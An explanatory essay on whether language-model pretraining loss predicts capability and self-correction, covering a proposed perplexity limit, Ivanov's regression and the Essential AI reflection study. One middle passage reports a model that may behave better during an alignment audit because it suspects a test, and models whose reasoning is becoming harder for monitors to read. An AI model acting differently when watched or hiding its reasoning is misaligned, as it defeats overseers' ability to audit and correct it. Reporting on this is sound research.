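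This is close agreement, though Anthropic was presumably also improving its post-training during those months. The points gained for a given fall in loss varied too. Fable 5.1 gained 4.7 points over Fable 5 with a fall of 0.002, while the November model gained 6.9 points over Fable 5.2 with a fall of 0.012.

Longer trends fit Kaplan's account fairly well. Around April 2024, during the long plateau in OpenAI's loss, the best score on Epoch's index began to rise almost twice as fast. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning.

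In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of notes begun that year, the blogger nostalgebraist attributes the 2024 break to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scores showed a similar doubling of pace only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests that this may be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later. The cause is harder to isolate for Anthropic, however, because its loss also fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 by April 2026.

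### Ivanov's regression

Kaplan picked the pairs to illustrate an argument, so they can't show how much capability usually changes at a fixed loss. Ivanov estimated this from every open-weight reasoning model with a score on Epoch's index and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the machine. That left 19 models, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026.

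Ivanov measured each base model's log-perplexity on web text, code and miscellaneous documents, and adjusted the results for differences between tokenizers. All the text dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs, so none of them could have memorised it. Ivanov then fitted a linear formula:

index score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The coefficient c is the expected difference between two models with the same log-perplexity released a year apart. It was 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. Over the same period, the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives the main result, that open-weight models at fixed perplexity improved 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with an interval from 35% to 75%. Restricting the sample, for example to models from one company, can change the estimate, but 52% stays within the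 error bars.

Ivanov concludes that a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to closed models, which Ivanov calls "far from given". The slowdown could be smaller because companies under a limit would probably put more effort into post-training, which could make progress at fixed perplexity faster than it was in this sample. Ivanov doesn't treat this as a decisive objection to a limit, since halving the speed may still be worthwhile.

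The same regression is also good evidence that loss predicts capability. Log-perplexity and release date together explain 90% of the variation in the models' scores (R² = 0.90). Release date can't separate small models from large ones released in the same month, so log-perplexity probably accounts for much of the fit. If 6.9 of the 13.3 points came at fixed perplexity, the other 6.4 went with falling perplexity, so lower loss and everything else contributed about equally.

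The high R² should be read with some caution. The sample runs from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and the models differ so much in quality that almost any sensible measure would put most of them in the right order. Companies and regulators mostly want to compare the strongest models, whose losses are much closer together. Nineteen models is also a small sample for fitting three coefficients, especially if several come from the same company.

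The evidence also doesn't justify crediting post-training with all 6.9 points, because release date reflects anything that changed over those 18 months without lowering the loss on Ivanov's texts. Better post-training is the obvious candidate, but choosing pretraining data to help with mathematics, letting models write more before answering, or paying more attention to the benchmarks in the index could have a similar effect.

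Kaplan's pairs suggest that scores change faster at equal loss than Ivanov estimates. From GPT-4o to o1, the change is about 26 points a year, almost four times Ivanov's figure. This is probably partly because that step includes the introduction of reasoning, while Ivanov's sample consists entirely of reasoning models. The change from o1 to o3 was still fast, at about 20 points a year, but OpenAI was then only beginning to scale up reasoning training. The pairs show how much scores can change at a fixed loss, but Ivanov's estimate is a better guide to how much they usually change.

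### Does post-training only draw out what was there?

Pachocki can reply that reinforcement learning mostly makes use of abilities the model gained in pretraining. On that account, GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss because they have the same underlying intelligence, and reinforcement learning trained o1 to use more of it.

Kaplan's pairs can't refute this view, because o1 should score higher than GPT-4o at the same loss whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only brings out ones the base model already had. Ivanov's regression has the same limitation because it uses scores from finished models. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers have to test the base model before post-training, for instance by checking whether it already produces some correct answers when it tries a problem many times.

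Under the harnessing account, a better base model should gain more from the same post-training, and Shen and colleagues found this in chess. If loss sets a ceiling, improvement at a fixed loss should also eventually slow down and stop. Neither Kaplan's figures nor Ivanov's show where that would happen. Scores rose by 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1 and by 6.5 from o1 to o3, but we can't tell whether the returns were falling without knowing how much training went into each step. Ivanov's formula assumes a constant yearly gain, and 19 models over 18 months are too few to detect a modest slowdown.

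The ceiling on what post-training can achieve could also be very high. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, say it is unclear how far progress in post-training depends on better base models. They find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build even smarter systems under the same perplexity limit. This is compatible with the view that post-training creates nothing new.

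So even if Pachocki is right about where ability comes from, loss can still be a poor guide to a finished model. GPT-4o may have had much of o1's ability in latent form, but the model its users got scored 15 points lower than o1. The pairs show that two finished models with equal loss can differ substantially in capability.

### What the index leaves out

A higher index score doesn't necessarily mean better self-correction. Suppose two models each end a test with 80 right answers out of 100. One got all 80 right at the first attempt and changed nothing. The other started with 60, repaired 22 of its 40 errors and changed two right answers to wrong ones. The second model has a repair rate of 55% and the first has a repair rate of zero, but their benchmark scores are the same. The index is built from such scores, so it doesn't capture the difference.

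Some of the 15.5-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 could well come from o1 catching its own errors before it gives a final answer. The gap could also come from o1 making fewer mistakes to begin with, or from breaking a problem into smaller steps. Ivanov's 6.9 points a year are ambiguous in the same way, so self-correction at fixed loss could be improving faster than the index or not improving at all.

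A more direct comparison would give both models in an equal-loss pair the same right and wrong solutions, then count how many wrong ones each model fixes and how many right ones it breaks. It would also need to adjust for how many problems each model can solve from scratch. If o1 still did much better, this would be good evidence that self-correction can improve without any fall in loss.

### What a limit would do to training and to the measure

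Kaplan's other objections concern what would happen if companies had to keep their loss above an agreed value. A natural response would be to start with a smaller, cheaper base model and apply much more reinforcement learning. A company might even move some ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage, where it wouldn't count toward the limit.

Kaplan thinks the resulting models could be less safe. Anthropic post-trained four models at about the same time and scored each for misaligned behaviour in an automated audit, where lower is better. 机器之心 reports scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, so the score improved as the base models became larger and stronger. Kaplan calls this result preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test, which could have made it behave better during the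 audit.

The proposed reason is that stronger base models generalise better from alignment training, while heavy reinforcement learning magnifies any mistake in how developers assign rewards. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns those rewards. There is evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a shorter Chinese report on the post.

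A serious counterargument is that models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less readable, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its reasoning text when asked. Kaplan concedes these points but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

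This also affects how researchers measure self-correction. If a model with lower loss can check its work without writing the check down, counting phrases such as "wait, that's wrong" will miss some of its corrections. Researchers who rely on such phrases could conclude that self-correction is declining when the model has only stopped writing it down.

The remaining objection is that a company could raise its reported loss without making its product any worse. Customers don't buy a model for its loss, so reporting a high one does the company almost no harm. To lower its score on a capability index, the company would have to release a worse model or misreport the results, and Kaplan thinks auditors could catch misreporting more easily.

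Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but it would give a probability of zero to any token containing a Z, which would make its loss infinite because loss is the negative logarithm of the probability. A company could also raise the loss substantially without reducing the probability to zero. If one token in every thousand contained a Z and the model gave each of them a probability of e^−100, those tokens alone would add 0.1 to the average loss, which is more than the entire difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

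Auditors would spot that trick easily. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could read the training code and data, and run a short training pass to recover any ability the company had hidden. Overall, they support a perplexity limit because they expect people to notice the worst abuses and improve the standard. They are less confident about changes a company might make for honest reasons, such as using an unusual tokenizer or training the model to predict several tokens at once.

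Kaplan lists more ways to raise the loss without weakening the model that comes out of reinforcement learning. A developer could add other objectives to next-token prediction or switch to text diffusion, which generates text by repeatedly refining a whole passage. It could also let the test documents differ in format from the training data, or change how it reduces the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model's parameters. Developers normally lower the rate near the end of pretraining, which usually reduces the loss noticeably.

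When OpenAI and Anthropic were collecting the loss figures they have now published, nobody had a reason to raise their loss on purpose. But developers also change objectives, document formats and learning-rate schedules for ordinary engineering reasons, and those changes can move the loss just as much. Two companies could train equally capable models and report different losses only because one reduced its learning rate further before measuring.

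## The view that average loss is a flawed measure even of the base model

Average loss can mislead even when a developer measures it honestly and before any post-training. Because loss is averaged over all tokens, a large change at a rare token hardly moves it. Loss also depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Two models with the same loss can work differently inside, so that one does better on other tasks or learns more from later training.

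### Rare tokens

If a model needs to correct itself once in 10,000 tokens, as in the earlier example, raising the probability of the right continuation at that point from 0.01 to 0.5 lowers the average loss by only 0.0004. But when its output is sampled, the model would start a correction half the time instead of 1% of the time.

A model could get the same 0.0004 reduction in loss by raising the probability of every token by 0.04%, for example from 50% to 50.02%. At OpenAI's pace before 2026, ordinary progress lowered the loss by that much about every week. The frequency of such moments in this example is a guess, and text with worked mathematics may contain many more of them. Still, a developer who wants to detect this kind of improvement probably has to measure the loss only on the tokens at those moments, as the LongPPL metric does for the important tokens in long documents.

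*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports a real case in which the rare ability is knowing what uncommon words mean. The researchers quantized small models, storing each parameter with fewer bits to save memory, and then asked them for definitions. Quantized LFM2.5 and Qwen2.5 models had almost the same perplexity (24.8 and 25.0), but the LFM2.5 model could define 60.4% of the rare words and the Qwen2.5 model only 29.1%.

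Averaging may not explain all of that gap, because the two models have different tokenizers, so their perplexities aren't strictly comparable. Perplexity still showed how badly quantization had damaged a model overall, though not which abilities the model had lost. Across nine heavily quantized models, those whose perplexity rose the most also lost the most definitions, with a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean exactly the same order.

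A small share of tokens with high loss can also count for too much in the average. In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 34 million parameters on simple children's stories and looked at how its loss was spread over the tokens. About 6.5% of the tokens had a loss above 5. The published ranges imply that these tokens made up at least 24% of the average loss, while the 47% of tokens with a loss below 0.5 made up at most 9%. A model can therefore improve on most tokens and still have a higher average loss if it does much worse on a few.

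Guo and colleagues produced this effect on purpose. They trained a second model of the same size to imitate only the first model's five most probable tokens at each position. The second model had a lower median loss than the first (0.525 against 0.609) but a much higher mean loss (1.708 against 1.442). Claude Sonnet 4, as judge, rated the second model's stories 2.06 out of 5 and the first model's 2.01, a difference that could be due to chance. Based on mean loss alone, one would have expected the second model's stories to be clearly worse.

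They found something similar after teaching a Qwen model 120 invented facts. Between the fourth and twelfth passes through the training data, the model's mean loss on new phrasings of the questions rose by 60%, while its accuracy fell only from 87.7% to 84.8%. Many of the tokens with the highest loss came from fill-in-the-blank questions, where the model tended to write a question mark. It could answer differently worded questions about the same facts.

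Guo and colleagues recommend reporting the median loss alongside the mean. That would help in cases like these, but not with self-correction, because the median would stay the same whatever the loss was on one token in 10,000.

### A confident mistake with a low loss

A single wrong token can ruin a copied password or a long calculation. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied such mistakes with a copying task in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. The model receives a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol and must reproduce the string exactly.

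Suppose a model can correctly copy some endless string up to any length, always giving the right bit a probability of at least 1 − γ. They prove that for any margin ε > 0 and every sufficiently large length, there is another string of that length that the model copies wrongly with a log-perplexity below −ln(1 − γ) + ε.

Language models are usually Transformers, and the proof relies on an earlier theorem that changing a small enough share of a Transformer's input barely changes its output probabilities. If one flips a single bit in a very long string, the model still outputs the original string, so it gets the flipped bit wrong. The loss is high at that one position, but averaging over a long enough string makes its effect as small as one likes.

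For example, suppose the model assigns 99.9% probability to every bit of the original string, and so 0.1% to the flipped bit. At 1,000 bits, the average loss is 0.0010 for the string it copies correctly and 0.0079 for the one it gets wrong. At 100,000 bits, the two losses are 0.0010 and 0.0011, although the second copy is still wrong.

The same averaging can weaken training. If the model becomes almost certain of the original string, its loss on the altered string and the update from training on that string also approach zero, so the model learns almost nothing from an example it gets wrong.

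The theorem covers Transformers that represent the positions of tokens in a certain way, as most current models do, and it assumes that the model always outputs the most probable bit. It also requires the model to copy one string correctly at every length. This is the most demanding condition, because real models tend to lose their place in long repetitive strings. The theorem shows that such failures exist but not how common they are.

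Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, using a string of zeros and the same string with a 1 at the end. As the strings got longer, the model's probability of copying the zeros stayed fairly high, but its probability of copying the final 1 collapsed. The log-perplexities of the two strings also drew closer. The results were noisy, partly because Gemma sometimes predicted a new line or the end of its turn too early, but the trends were in the expected direction.

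### Accuracy and confidence

Averaging over many tokens is the main cause of the copying result, as Veličković and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that loss has another problem, which appears even with a single yes-or-no prediction. Suppose a model is right in a share a of cases and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c. Its loss is:

loss = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

A less accurate model can have a lower average loss. A model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.80 has a loss of 0.50, while one that is right 85% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a loss of 0.70. The second model's loss is higher because it gives the right answer a probability of only 0.01 whenever it is wrong.

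Setting the formula equal to 0.50 gives the accuracy that a more confident model needs to match the first one:

| Confidence | Accuracy needed for a loss of 0.50 |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80.0% |
| 0.90 | 82.0% |
| 0.95 | 84.7% |
| 0.99 | 89.3% |
| 0.999 | 92.8% |

Veličković and colleagues call a curve through such points an iso-perplexity curve. A model below the curve has a higher loss than the starting model, even if it is more accurate. A model can also become less accurate and still lower its loss if it was underconfident to begin with. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.60 has a loss of 0.55. If its accuracy fell to 77% while its confidence rose to 0.80, its loss would fall slightly, to 0.54.

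However, these reversals depend on at least one model having the wrong level of confidence. If the 85% model lowered its confidence from 0.99 to 0.85, its loss would be 0.42, and choosing by loss would pick the right model. Loss is also meant to penalise unjustified confidence. A model that is nearly certain of everything has little reason to check its answers, so the penalty may be an advantage for someone interested in self-correction. But loss alone can't show whether a model is inaccurate or merely overconfident, so a separate test of calibration is needed.

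To see how often ranking real models by loss gives the wrong order, Veličković and colleagues trained a small Transformer for 5,000 steps to determine whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 bits, loss and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so lower loss nearly always meant higher accuracy. On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive. The most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst losses and was one of the most confident.

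This is an extreme test, because Transformers are known to have trouble with this task on strings longer than those in their training data. But self-correction may involve a milder version of the same shift. Developers usually measure held-out loss on text from the same kinds of sources as the training data, most of it written by people. A model that revises its work has to judge its own text, which may contain different mistakes from those in human text. If it does, a good loss on human text is weaker evidence of how well the model will judge its own.

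### Splitting the loss into three parts

The formula for yes-or-no predictions treats confidence as a single number. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses ranks to separate accuracy from confidence in real language models. For each token, it counts how many wrong tokens the model gave a higher probability than the right one. A count of 0 means the right token ranked first.

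They then group the tokens by this count, e. The share of tokens in each group is pₑ, and Qₑ is the typical probability the model gave the right token in that group (the geometric mean). C is the sum of all the Qₑ, and qₑ is Qₑ divided by C. The loss then splits exactly into three terms:

loss = −Σ pₑ ln pₑ + Σ pₑ ln(pₑ ÷ qₑ) − ln C

The first term, error-entropy, depends only on the ranks of the right tokens. It is low when the right token nearly always has the same rank, which in a trained model is first. The second term, self-alignment, measures how far the pattern of probabilities differs from the pattern of ranks. The third contains ln C, which Yan and colleagues call confidence. It is high when the model gives right tokens high probabilities at every rank.

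Suppose a model ranks the correct token first 80% of the time, typically giving it a probability of 0.7, and second 20% of the time, typically giving it 0.1. Error-entropy is 0.50, self-alignment is 0.02 and the confidence term is 0.22, for a loss of about 0.75. If the model raises the two probabilities to 0.875 and 0.125, the loss falls to 0.52 even though no token has changed rank.

Yan and colleagues measured the three terms in 32 models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters, on Wikipedia, web text and code. They checked how well each term followed a power law, in which every tenfold increase in model size reduces the value by the same percentage. Error-entropy did so consistently, but self-alignment and confidence showed no stable pattern across the models.

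Error-entropy makes up nearly 90% of the loss in small models and a smaller share in large ones. Yan and colleagues think this explains why loss falls more slowly than a power law predicts in very large models. If they are right, loss is a less direct measure of how well the largest models rank tokens, and these are the models that companies most want to compare.

But the practical advantage of error-entropy is fairly small. When fitted to all the models together, a power law explained 86% of the variation in error-entropy on Wikipedia, against 84% for the whole loss. On web text the figures were 90% and 87%, and on code 72% and 67%. The slowdown may also simply mean that the loss is approaching its floor. Error-entropy must have a floor too, since even a perfect predictor can't always rank the next token first.

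*Stop Jostling* (2026) shows that a model can rank the right token higher while giving it less probability. Its method was meant to help languages with little training text. Ordinary training lowers the probability of every token that doesn't come next, so it pushes tokens from a rare language down almost constantly. The method stops pushing an irrelevant token down once it is below a threshold. The resulting models ranked the right token higher, even in languages with plenty of text, but had worse perplexity because the many unlikely tokens together kept too much probability, leaving less for the right one.

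Ranks have their own drawback as a measure of self-correction, because a token's probability can rise a lot without changing its rank. Suppose "wait" is the second most probable token after an error, and its probability rises from 0.01 to 0.4 while it stays second. A model that samples its output will now use it 40 times as often. Error-entropy is also an average over all tokens, so it reflects rare corrections no better than the loss does.

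### Equal loss, different solutions

A model can arrive at the same predictions in more than one way, so even a perfect set of probabilities would not show how the model produced them. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) argued this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They generated artificial text from known rules so that they could calculate the right probabilities and the lowest possible loss. Their models learned to fill in a hidden token in a sentence, a slightly different task from predicting the next one.

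Liu and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal representations to test how much useful information they contained. They found three situations in which models with almost the same loss got different results. Models kept improving on the test after their loss had stopped falling. Larger models did better than smaller ones, by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points depending on the dataset. Results also differed by training method.

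To compare methods, they trained one model normally and another with an extra objective designed to make its representations less useful. The losses were 3.204 and 3.206 respectively, but on one of the tests the normal model scored 49.2% and the other model scored 42.3%. They also considered a lookup table, a hypothetical model whose internal representation of a sentence is the list of correct probabilities. It has the lowest possible loss, 3.196, and scored 39.7%.

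Liu and colleagues propose flatness as the explanation, meaning how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Among models with the same loss, flatter ones did better, and they proved that a standard training method gradually moves towards flatter solutions once it has reached the lowest loss. A model that has learned the rule behind the text may be flatter than one that has memorised many cases.

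This was good evidence that models with equal loss can differ in ability, but weak evidence about how often the difference matters. The text was artificial, one of the models came from a deliberate attempt at sabotage, and the effect was strongest near the lowest possible loss, which models trained on real text have not reached.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect under ordinary conditions, in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. Weight decay is a routine setting, usually 0.1, that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. They trained five groups of models on real text, varying only the weight decay within each group. They then fine-tuned the models on 12 tasks, including six that required written reasoning. The table gives the best of the values they tried.

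| Model design | Training tokens per parameter | Weight decay with the lowest loss | Weight decay with the best reasoning after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, a developer who chose the weight decay with the lowest loss would not have got the best model after fine-tuning. The clearest case is the OLMo-2 group with the longest training. The usual weight decay of 0.1 gave a loss of 2.6088, while 0.3 and 1.0 gave 2.6208 and 2.7064. The two models with higher loss did noticeably better after fine-tuning, even though the perplexity of the model trained at 1.0 was about 10% worse.

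Han and colleagues suggest that stronger weight decay helps a model learn new tasks by leaving it with better organised representations and less detail specific to its training text. They say the evidence for this explanation is only correlational. The effect on fine-tuning is better established, because the models in each group differed only in weight decay. This effect matters for self-correction because companies usually wait until after pretraining to teach models to check their work, and a base model with a slightly higher loss might learn this better. Han and colleagues didn't test that possibility, or any reinforcement learning.

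Base models with nearly equal loss can also differ before any fine-tuning. *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters in response to its errors. A standard optimizer such as AdamW lowers the average loss over all kinds of training text. The Nexus optimizer also favours adjustments that help with several kinds of text at once. To do this, it makes small trial adjustments to a copy of the model, one batch of text after another, then uses the total change in the copy's parameters to update the real model.

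A 3-billion-parameter model had a loss of 1.606 when trained with AdamW and 1.602 when trained with Nexus. The Nexus model scored 59% on GSM8K, compared with 44% for the AdamW model, and averaged 40.3% over eight benchmarks, compared with 37.1%. The gain in the average grew steadily with model size, from 0.8 points at the smallest size to 3.2 at the largest.

### How large the exceptions are

Defenders of loss can reply that these are exceptions to a strong trend, and several of the same studies support them. Among 18 of Guo and colleagues' checkpoints that differed only in size, learning rate and length of training, ranking the models by mean loss gave almost exactly the judge's order (rank correlation −0.977). The failures came from the models trained to imitate another model. Han and colleagues also say that lower loss usually accompanies better results, as it did in the pretraining experiments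 that supported Pachocki's view.

Some exceptions also reflect a limitation of the test more than a flaw in loss as a measure. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) compared very small models, with 16 million parameters, that had clearly different perplexities. After full fine-tuning, they all scored between 50.0 and 53.1 on GLUE, a set of language tasks. But models that started from random parameters, with no pretraining, scored between 50.9 and 52.6. Pretraining made no clear difference to the scores, so they can't show whether pretraining loss matters.

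The Nexus experiments allow a rough estimate of the size of an exception, because Chen and colleagues also changed the AdamW model in ways that did lower the loss. Muon is another optimizer, and a cosine schedule is a different way to reduce the learning rate during training.

| Change to the 3B AdamW model | Change in loss | Change in average score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nexus | −0.004 | +3.2 |
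| Muon | −0.029 | +2.3 |
| Twice as many training tokens | −0.015 | +0.9 |
| Cosine schedule | −0.080 | +3.9 |

At the rates implied by the last three rows, a gain of 3.2 points would normally require the loss to fall by about 0.04 to 0.07. The 3-billion AdamW model has a loss 0.22 lower than the 1-billion model and an average score 15 points higher, so the exception is about a fifth of the difference in score between those two sizes. That is enough to change the order of two similar models, but not to make a small model score like a large one.

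The 15-point gain on GSM8K is less robust than the average gain. It disappeared with the cosine schedule, where AdamW scored 60% and Nexus 59%. Scores on single benchmarks also varied considerably for no obvious reason. AdamW's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 32.8% to 23.4% when the researchers doubled the training tokens. The average gain was still 2.4 points with the cosine schedule and 3.7 with twice the tokens.

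Most optimizers may not produce such an exception. When Chen and colleagues plotted loss on the benchmark answers against pretraining loss, the curves for AdamW and Muon almost completely overlapped. Part of the Nexus advantage also appeared in the loss on other text. Nexus lowered the loss by 0.012 on a separate collection of documents, three times as much as on text like its training data. The choice of held-out text is therefore part of the problem, and a developer can choose better text and still use loss as a measure.

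It seems reasonable to trust loss only when base models had similar training and their losses differ widely. Recent models from the same company often have similar losses. Claude Fable 5.1's loss was less than 1% below Fable 5's, whereas 0.04 to 0.07 is about 2.5% to 4% of the loss in the Nexus experiments. Anthropic measures its loss on different text, so this comparison is only approximate.

The general trend is weaker evidence about self-correction, which none of these experiments measured. A large improvement at moments of correction would lower the loss by only 0.0004, about a hundredth of a 0.04 margin. If models with lower loss do correct themselves better, it is probably because the other skills that lower the loss also help with self-correction, as defenders of the compression argument suggest.

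## Does self-correction improve as pretraining proceeds?

The most direct way to test whether self-correction improves as prediction does is to give successive checkpoints of a model mistakes to fix. Essential AI did this in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (April 2025). A few months earlier, DeepSeek had reported that reflection emerged in its models during reinforcement learning. Essential AI found signs of it well before that stage, during pretraining. Later checkpoints recovered from more of the errors that others had inserted, but the trend was much weaker for the models' own errors.

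### Forty checkpoints and six benchmarks

The checkpoints came from three OLMo-2 models: 19 from the 7-billion-parameter model, 10 from the 13-billion model and 11 from the 32-billion model. The earliest had been trained on 38 billion tokens and the latest on about 6 trillion. All came from the main stage of pretraining, before mid-training, a shorter stage of next-token training on a different mixture of text.

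Essential AI planted errors in six benchmarks. GSM8K-Platinum is a cleaned version of GSM8K. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) contains 27 kinds of reasoning task. In CruxEval, the model is given a short Python function and must find either an input that produces a given output (CruxEval-I) or the output for a given input (CruxEval-O). TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions.

For the maths problems, a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, turned each correct solution into a small program, altered the program and translated it back into words. The seven kinds of alteration included changing an arithmetic operation, leaving out a step and adding a pointless one. Applying all seven to 1,319 GSM8K questions gave 9,233 faulty solutions, and 9,070 remained after the researchers dropped those whose answer hadn't changed. For TriviaQA, the model instead saw a passage that resembled the right source but lacked the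 answer, together with the answer to a different question. Recovering from this means resisting a misleading document, which is a rather different skill from finding a mistake in a calculation.

A correct final answer counted as a recovery. To find out whether the model had also acknowledged the mistake, the researchers gave its output to DeepSeek-V3 with a description of explicit reflection and a few examples. They checked this classifier against human labels for 360 outputs from three of the benchmarks. When it labeled an output as explicit reflection, it was right 95% to 100% of the time, but it found only 76% of the real cases on CruxEval-O, 71% on GSM8K and 61% on TriviaQA. If those samples were typical, the true rates of explicit reflection were about 1.3 to 1.6 times the reported rates.

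### Recovering from planted errors

The table gives the results for planted errors. The last four columns are correlations with the logarithm of pretraining compute, where 1 means a perfectly straight rising line and 0 means no linear trend. "Explicit and correct" is the share of all items on which the model both acknowledged the mistake and got the right answer.

| Benchmark | Items | Checkpoints with any recovery (of 40) | Accuracy | Explicit reflection | Explicit and correct | Implicit and correct |
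|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 6,511 | 40 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| CruxEval-I | 605 | 31 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| CruxEval-O | 704 | 40 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| GSM8K | 9,070 | 40 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | 8,223 | 40 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 | −0.01 |
| TriviaQA | 2,961 | 40 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Accuracy rose with compute on every benchmark, with correlations from 0.70 to 0.84. The models also acknowledged errors more often, and some did so quite early. After 198 billion tokens, about a twentieth of its full training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered one BBH question with "Wait, we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8." Accuracy followed a similar trend across six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Essential AI had only the finished base models for Qwen2.5, so it couldn't follow them through training.

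On the two maths benchmarks, almost all of the rise came from explicit reflection. The share of items the model got right without mentioning an error hardly changed. This seems to answer the objection that a model could score well by ignoring the planted reasoning and solving the problem from scratch, because that share should then have grown too.

The answer is weaker than it looks, because the implicit column counts successes as a share of all items. As models acknowledge more errors, fewer items remain that they could solve without acknowledging the error. Suppose a model acknowledges the error on 20% of items and gets 20% of the others right. Its implicit score is 16%. If it later acknowledges the error on 60% of items and gets 40% of the others right, its implicit score is still 16%, even though its success rate on items where it doesn't acknowledge the error has doubled.

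### What the word "Wait," contributes

Essential AI also ran GSM8K-Platinum with nothing after the faulty reasoning, and with "Wait, I made a mistake" in place of the plain "Wait,". The accuracy with "Wait," was close to a weighted average of the results under those two conditions:

accuracy with "Wait," = e × B + (1 − e) × A

Here e is the share of outputs in which the model acknowledges an error after "Wait,". B is its accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake", and A is its rate of implicit recovery with no trigger.

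Suppose B is 60% and A is 20%. A checkpoint that acknowledges an error a quarter of the time would score 30%, and a later one that does so three-quarters of the time would score 50%. The later checkpoint would score 20 points higher without being any better at fixing a mistake it had been told about. In the experiment, recovery without a trigger also improved, so the growth in e explains only part of the gain.

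The formula fits if a model that acknowledges the error does about as well as one that has been told of it. So acknowledging the mistake seems to be a large part of the difficulty with planted errors in school maths. But the experimenters supplied the "Wait,", and these models would seldom have written it themselves. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Inherited, Not Invented* that the finished OLMo-2 7B base model wrote "wait" only 0.16 times per thousand tokens when solving maths problems.

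Another test compared perplexity on two versions of the same faulty reasoning, one ending in the wrong answer that followed from it and the other in the right answer that contradicted it. The models consistently assigned a higher probability to the version with the wrong answer. The gap narrowed during pretraining and was close to zero for some checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter model, but it never reversed. This fits the earlier argument that next-token training teaches a model to continue a writer's mistakes. Better prediction seems to have weakened the models' preference for the wrong answer without making them prefer the correct one.

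### The models' own errors

In the other half of the study, each checkpoint continued from faulty reasoning that its own model had produced. Every item started from a wrong answer, so accuracy here is the repair rate.

| Benchmark | Items (7B, 13B, 32B) | Checkpoints with any repair (of 40) | Accuracy | Explicit reflection | Explicit and correct | Implicit and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
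| BBH | 712, 988, 588 | 35 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.03 |
| CruxEval-I | 276, 260, 181 | 21 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| CruxEval-O | 310, 313, 243 | 22 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| GSM8K | 140, 129, 68 | 28 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | 113, 106, 50 | 26 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| TriviaQA | 41, 83, 51 | 22 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.31 | −0.11 |

When models have to correct their own errors, the correlation between accuracy and log compute averages 0.36 (range 0.09 to 0.69), compared with 0.76 for planted errors. The rate of explicit reflection still rises clearly with compute, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.88. Essential AI writes that the models showed some ability to self-correct in about 64.2% of task attempts, but that figure is the share of checkpoint-benchmark pairs (154 of 240) in which the model corrected at least one error.

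Essential AI concludes that models learn to reflect on their errors before they learn to correct them. On CruxEval-I, the models began to point out errors well before they began to fix them. This order is plausible because noticing that an answer is wrong takes less skill than producing a better one. In one of the study's examples, a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint continued from a planted solution that called for 0.0375 trucks to carry some flagstones. The model correctly noted that this was not a whole number, but then gave 0.037 trucks as its answer.

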